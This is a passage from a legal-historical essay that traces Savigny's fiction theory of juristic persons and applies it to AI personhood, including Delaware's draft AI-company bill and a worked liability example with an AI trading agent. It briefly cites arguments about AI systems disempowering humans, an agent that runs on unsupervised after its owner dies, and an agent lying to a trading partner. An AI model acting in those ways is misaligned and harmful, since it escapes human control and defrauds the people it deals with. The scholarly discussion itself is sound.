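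In 1888 the Reichsgericht held that a Prussian mining company continued to exist after all its shares passed to one owner. Fleischer counts this as a practical victory for Savigny, but the court relied on the Digest text. The judgment therefore shows that Savigny's result was workable, but is weaker evidence that the judges got it from him.

In their published reasons of 1888, the drafters of the German Civil Code left it to scholars to construct and justify the concept of the juristic person. But they said that, in a juristic person, positive enactment gives an association of people or a collection of assets the capacity to have property, which in itself belongs only to natural persons. This is too close to Savigny's account to be accidental, but the drafters need not have worked from the *System*, because Puchta and Windscheid had put similar views into the standard textbooks, and Windscheid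 sat on the first drafting commission.

The German Civil Code, as first enacted, had different rules for different kinds of juristic person. Under § 21, an association with a non-commercial purpose acquired legal capacity when the local court entered it in the register. Under § 22, an association that carried on a business needed a grant from the state, unless a special imperial law applied to it. Under § 80, a foundation needed the state's approval in addition to the founder's act. A weavers' reading club could therefore register, while a merchant who wanted to found a hospital had to apply for approval, yet both bodies would have the same legal capacity. This difference would be hard to explain if the nature of juristic persons determined how they must come into being.

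Registration was also subject to an openly political restriction. The authorities could object to an association with a political, religious or social-policy aim, and trade unions generally stayed off the register.

### England, the United States and France

The two best-known statements of the fiction in English predate Savigny's theory. In 1612 Edward Coke, an English chief justice, described a corporation as invisible, immortal and resting only in the "consideration of the law", and said that nobody could create one without the king. In 1819 John Marshall, Chief Justice of the United States, called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", existing only in contemplation of law. The likeness to Savigny comes at least partly from a common source. In his introduction to Gierke's *Political Theories of the Middle Age*, Maitland explains that the Italian theory of the *persona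 ficta* slowly spread from the Church courts to the king's courts, where the judges had no theory of their own to oppose it.

Real borrowing from Savigny came later, as in 1871, when the English judge William Markby drew on him in writing that treating banks and railway companies like ordinary people was "a pure fiction". Writers often count the *Salomon* case of 1897 as borrowing too. Aron Salomon had turned his boot business into a registered company in which he held 20,001 shares, and his wife and five children held one each. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make him pay its debts. The House of Lords refused, and Lord Halsbury reasoned that if the company was a legal entity at all, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon. The judges did not need Savigny to reach this result. They were applying a statute under which any seven people could form a company without asking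 the crown or a minister, so the case is another example of an artificial person without an individual concession.

Maitland's translation made Gierke's theory fashionable in England for a time. The theory had little to do with freedom of association there, because the English already had the trust, which let a few trustees hold property for a club or a chapel without the state's involvement. Maitland himself saw that the theory had awkward cases, and wondered whether a philosopher who allowed the state a real will would also have to allow one to a one-man company, distinct from the wills of the one man and "his six humble associates".

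In the United States, the real-entity theory gained ground late in the nineteenth century as registration replaced individual charters. The legal historian Morton Horwitz argues that its main effect was to legitimise big business, since the state had no special reason to regulate a company it had not created. Gierke had used much the same theory on behalf of associations that the authorities distrusted.

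France was suspicious of corporate bodies before Savigny's theory influenced its jurists in the second half of the nineteenth century. The revolutionaries of 1789 wanted nothing to stand between the citizen and the state, and the Le Chapelier law of 1791 suppressed trade corporations. *Le droit à l'épreuve de la société*, a study of the jurist Raymond Saleilles, quotes the politician Émile Ollivier's later complaint that the Revolution had turned individuals into "grains of dust without cohesion". Saleilles and others later brought in Gierke's ideas, and in 1954 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, recognised a works committee as a legal person although the legislature had not declared it one.

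The court held that legal personality belongs in principle to any group able to express itself collectively in defence of lawful interests, and is not created by statute. It also accepted that the legislature could take personality away from particular kinds of group, which is close to Gierke's position. The judgment contradicts § 89 more directly than registration does, because the committee had neither a permit nor a register entry. It also raises the bookseller's problem again, since someone who deals with such a group may have to go to court to find out whether it is a legal person.

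## The fiction theory as a template for AI personhood

In 1954 the French court recognised a legal person that no legislature had created. The usual argument for *AI personhood* (legal capacity given to an AI system itself, whatever its moral status) starts instead from what a legislature can create if it wants to:

1. Legal capacity need not track humanity or consciousness.
2. The law already gives legal capacity to corporations and foundations, which are neither human nor conscious.
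3. A legislature could therefore give it to an AI system.
4. So the question is whether it should.

This argument sounds like Savigny's, but writers on AI generally take the fiction from elsewhere. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) illustrates the fiction and concession theories with Marshall's "artificial being" and never mentions Savigny. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard 2025) traces the word "fictional" to the canonists, and *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre 2026) goes back to Innocent IV. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues 2025) builds on pragmatist philosophy and Elinor Ostrom's studies of property. Savigny's text is still useful for testing the argument.

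Savigny would accept the first step only as a statement about positive law, since in § 60 he holds that capacity originally belongs to human beings alone. The history of the word "person" gives it more support. Kurki, in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, notes that the Roman jurist Gaius mentioned slaves both as persons and as things, and that the German jurist Hermann Vultejus seems to have been the first to say that slaves were not legal persons at all. Leibniz allowed that a horse could own a bridle left to it in a will. Lawyers have clearly moved the boundary, but the history of the word can't settle Savigny's question of what justifies rights.

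The second step is true but leaves out that Savigny's juristic persons all hold only property, act through human beings and have no moral standing. Alexander and colleagues ask what will happen when people want to marry companion robots, leave them an inheritance or emancipate them. Savigny's juristic person could take the inheritance, but it couldn't marry or be emancipated, since it isn't a being that could be set free.

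Savigny's phrase "anything at all" in § 60 strongly supports the third step. Chesterman, working from modern law, similarly concludes that most legal systems could give AI systems personality, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. But "could" means only that a statute granting personality would be valid. Whether it would work depends on who acts for the new person and who pays its debts.

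Savigny's theory does not help with the fourth step. Under it, the state can grant legal personality, but the theory gives no reason to do so, so anyone who wants an AI system to own property needs another argument.

### Company or foundation?

People usually compare an AI system with a company. Chesterman thinks the comparison fails because a company is a group of people, and we can ultimately trace its decisions to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system is an artefact that even its makers may not understand.

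In Savigny's theory, a juristic person can exist without members. A hospital set up as a foundation has only assets and a purpose, and an AI system with some money and a goal looks similar. A foundation is the closer model if nobody owns the system or takes its profits, but a company is closer if an investor runs it for profit.

However, a foundation normally benefits somebody. The sick poor lose something if the hospital closes, but an agent whose only goal is to increase its own capital could stop trading without anyone losing anything. The hospital also has human administrators who order the beds and sign the contracts, so the part of Chesterman's objection about tracing decisions still applies.

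An AI system that acts by itself has no administrator, which makes it hard to fit into Savigny's theory. He held that only a being that thinks and wills can consent to a contract. If an AI system can consent, it needs no representative, but then it is unlike any juristic person he described. If it can't, it could own property, as a newborn can own a house, but could not sell it without a representative.

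A legislature can avoid the difficulty by attributing the system's output to somebody. As Chesterman notes, American statutes on electronic transactions already validate contracts that software concludes, binding the user without making the software a person. But if the software is the party to the contract, the law has to assume a will as well as a subject. Savigny never needed that second fiction, because the towns he wrote about acted through human officials such as mayors.

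A draft bill in Delaware comes close to adopting this template. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create an "artificial intelligence company" with an AI agent as its manager and a single member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business entity. The agent would act for the company as a mayor acts for a town, but the company would own the property and owe the debts, so this is not AI personhood in the strict sense.

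The Delaware draft presumes that the software agent intended whatever it did, along with any consequence that an ordinarily prudent individual would have foreseen. It also presumes that the company knows whatever the agent knows or can derive from its training. Savigny refused to assume a guilty state of mind in a town, but the draft assumes one in the software, which would make it much easier to hold the company liable for fraud.

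### A trading agent with 100,000 euros

Suppose a statute makes an AI trading agent a juristic person, and its operator endows it with 100,000 euros. The agent agrees to sell coffee to a roaster at a fixed price and fails to deliver. The roaster has to buy the coffee elsewhere for 250,000 euros more. The agent still has its 100,000 euros, and the operator has done nothing wrong.

Without the statute, the agent is the operator's tool, so the operator is the seller and owes the full 250,000 euros. With the statute, the agent is the seller. The roaster can take the agent's 100,000 euros but has no claim against anyone for the other 150,000. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but the statute shifts 150,000 euros of loss from the operator to the roaster.

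If the statute also requires the operator to insure the agent's debts, the insurer pays the missing 150,000 euros. If such a loss has a 2 per cent chance of occurring in any year, the insurer expects to pay 3,000 euros a year and will charge somewhat more, so the operator bears the cost of the risk through the premium.

| Rule | Paid from the agent's funds | Paid by the operator | Paid by the insurer | Left with the roaster |
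|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has no legal capacity | 0 | 250,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent has capacity, no insurance | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 150,000 |
| Agent has capacity, operator insures in full | 100,000 | 0 (apart from the premium) | 150,000 | 0 |
| Agent has capacity, cover capped at 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 (apart from the premium) | 100,000 | 50,000 |

The statute would also need a rule for an operator who never buys the policy. The simplest is that the operator owes whatever the insurer would have paid.

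The roaster's protection here comes from the insurance, not from the agent's legal capacity. A legislature could impose the same duty to insure on people who operate AI systems that have no legal capacity. So compulsory insurance answers an objection to AI personhood but is not a reason to grant it.

The roaster is worse off if the agent lies about having the coffee and the roaster sues for fraud. On Savigny's view of delicts, the agent owes at most what it gained. The neighbour who lost the oaks could sue the mayor for the rest, but no human official acts for the agent, so the roaster may have nobody to sue for the rest unless the operator is at fault. A legislator who borrows Savigny's fiction for AI therefore has to drop his view of delicts (§ 95), as the German Civil Code did for associations.

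The Delaware draft makes insurance optional and relies on capital instead. The member must keep the company "adequately capitalized", which requires, among other things, that its assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State. Suppose the minimum is 50,000 and the company has 100,000 in assets and 250,000 in debt. The member would have to pay in just over 200,000, and a creditor could enforce that duty.

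Yet under the draft, the member does not become liable for the company's debts, even indirectly "by way of contribution", merely by being the member. Read literally, the duty to top up the capital removes much of this protection. A court would have to decide which provision prevails, and therefore whether the roaster gets paid.

### Arguments over limited personhood

Chesterman's main worry is that legal personhood could shield the makers of AI systems from liability. Engineers could program autonomy into a system and then disclaim control over it. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for a crash, even if the car owned nothing and so could not pay. Chesterman would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for possible harm.

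The trading example supports the worry but also suggests a limit to it, because enough capital or insurance removes the shortfall. Chesterman accepts that the law could create corporate structures for AI systems if necessary, as long as any limit on liability is transparent and subject to the rules that bind other companies. Delaware's officials say they want something fairly similar.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the case for the Delaware company in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that a ban on autonomous commerce would fail and push the activity offshore, whereas a legal form gives injured people a defined target for their claims. Neither is a neutral observer, since Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would run the scheme and Nay heads Norm Ai, the firm leading its development (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*).

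Making an AI system a legal person so that it can be sued is useful only if the system has money, and it adds little when a known operator can be sued instead. The argument for personhood is stronger when the system has no operator. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there is nobody to hold responsible. Requiring operators to buy insurance would help only if somebody had paid the premiums in advance.

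When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can seize, or "arrest", the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues say that maritime law personifies the ship, and they take this as their model in suggesting that a court could seize an AI agent's capital or "arrest" its software.

Alexander and colleagues read such cases differently. In their view a claim against a thing gives it no legal standing, and merely lets the court bind everyone with an interest in it, including people it can't find. Their reading seems better, at least for comparison with Savigny. The ship owns nothing and owes nothing, and the court sells it as property. If a court can do the same with an abandoned agent and its funds, the victim can be paid without making the agent a person. (Software is an awkward thing to arrest, since other copies may still be running.)

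Leibo and colleagues have a broader reason for limited personhood, because they treat all personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community can take apart and reassemble. An AI system could, for example, have "sanctionability without suffrage". Savigny's juristic persons are similarly limited, with property rights but no family rights. But Leibo and colleagues hold that communities confer personhood even on human beings. For Savigny, a law that denies a human being legal capacity takes away something that person had by nature. Someone who wants flexible personhood for machines can still accept Savigny's premise about humans, and has good reason to.

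The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein defend limited rights for AI systems on grounds of safety. They argue that people and powerful AI systems with different goals could each have reason to attack first. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damage, both sides would have more to gain from trading peacefully. Savigny leaves out reasons of this kind. The argument depends, however, on courts being able to enforce the bargain against both sides, and this is least certain for the systems that would be most dangerous.

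Hoel and Aguirre fear the reverse, that almost any rights for AI would gradually lead to a "rights monster" that disempowers human beings. They want natural persons to stay in control of AI systems, and want the systems registered and their decisions readable in court. Slippery-slope arguments are often weak, because legislators can stop partway, but Savigny's limit to property would offer less protection than it seems. Someone with enough property can hire lawyers and lobbyists, and an AI system need never die, so its estate might never be divided among heirs.

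### If an AI system has interests of its own

These arguments treat personhood as a tool for other people's benefit. Some AI systems might one day have interests of their own, and the objection is that a fiction would then be the wrong basis for their rights.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish between fictional legal persons, such as companies, which the law *constitutes* and can abolish, and non-fictional ones, such as human beings, which the law *recognises* and whose rights rest on facts about their nature. They connect non-fictional personhood with what the United Nations calls *legal identity*. Human beings normally get this identity through registration at birth, and it brings basic rights such as due process and freedom from slavery.

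Personhood based on the fiction theory would give the wrong protection to an AI system with interests. The system could own a bank account but would have no defence against deletion. Under the Delaware draft, an official can order an artificial intelligence company dissolved for acting contrary to public policy, and the legislature can repeal the whole scheme. Neither act wrongs the company, just as winding up a hospital fund does not wrong the fund, but a being that could suffer or wanted to go on existing would have grounds for complaint.

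The fiction might also give rights to the wrong holder. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, but Alexander and colleagues argue that in such cases the person is really an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river. Similarly, a juristic person set up around an AI system could own the system's servers and sue over damage to them while the system itself remained an object.

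The objection succeeds against the fiction as the only basis for rights in such a case, but it doesn't show that any AI system has interests. Chesterman sees no evidence of consciousness in existing systems. Hoel and Aguirre think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and add that frontier systems are swarm-like, which makes it hard to find a single enduring subject that could hold rights. The objection also doesn't rule out the fiction for commercial purposes, since the law can treat someone as a person and also treat their company as one, as it did with Aron Salomon. If the law one day recognised an AI system for its own sake, it could still keep a separate fund for the system's trading debts.

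### What legislatures have done

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for robots, under which the most advanced might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Chesterman treats both this request and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia as publicity stunts. That seems harsh, since Parliament's resolution listed the status as one long-term option alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

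The Commission did not take up the idea, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The European Union chose to make the people responsible for the product liable. Its 2024 product liability directive counts software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect in it without being at fault.

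Several American states have used the same power of choice to rule out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and features of the environment, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising it. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with such prohibitions in 2026. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes Representative Adrielle Camuel's proposal that AI should be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability.

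A statute that says only that an AI system is not a person would not obviously prevent an AI system from running a company. In Delaware's scheme the company is the person, and the draft calls the agent a "person" only in its role as manager. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that the company could sue at the agent's direction, but the June draft lets only the member bring a claim in the company's name. Hoel and Aguirre nevertheless think the scheme gives the agent corporate rights in practice. Their view has some merit, since the agent would decide what the company buys and sells.

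The Delaware scheme is also much closer to Savigny's § 89 than modern company law is. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State, rather than a clerk, decides on each application to register an artificial intelligence company, and nobody can appeal its refusal. The company must put "AIC" or an equivalent in its name and tell anyone it deals with that it is a temporary test which the state does not endorse. These requirements partly replace the bodily "credential" that Savigny thought juristic persons lacked. The draft exempts the records that applicants submit from disclosure under the state's freedom of information law, so the public would learn less.

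On 26 October 2026 James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the proposal, as TechSpot reported in *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). According to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), the bill was still a draft on 19 November, and nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly.
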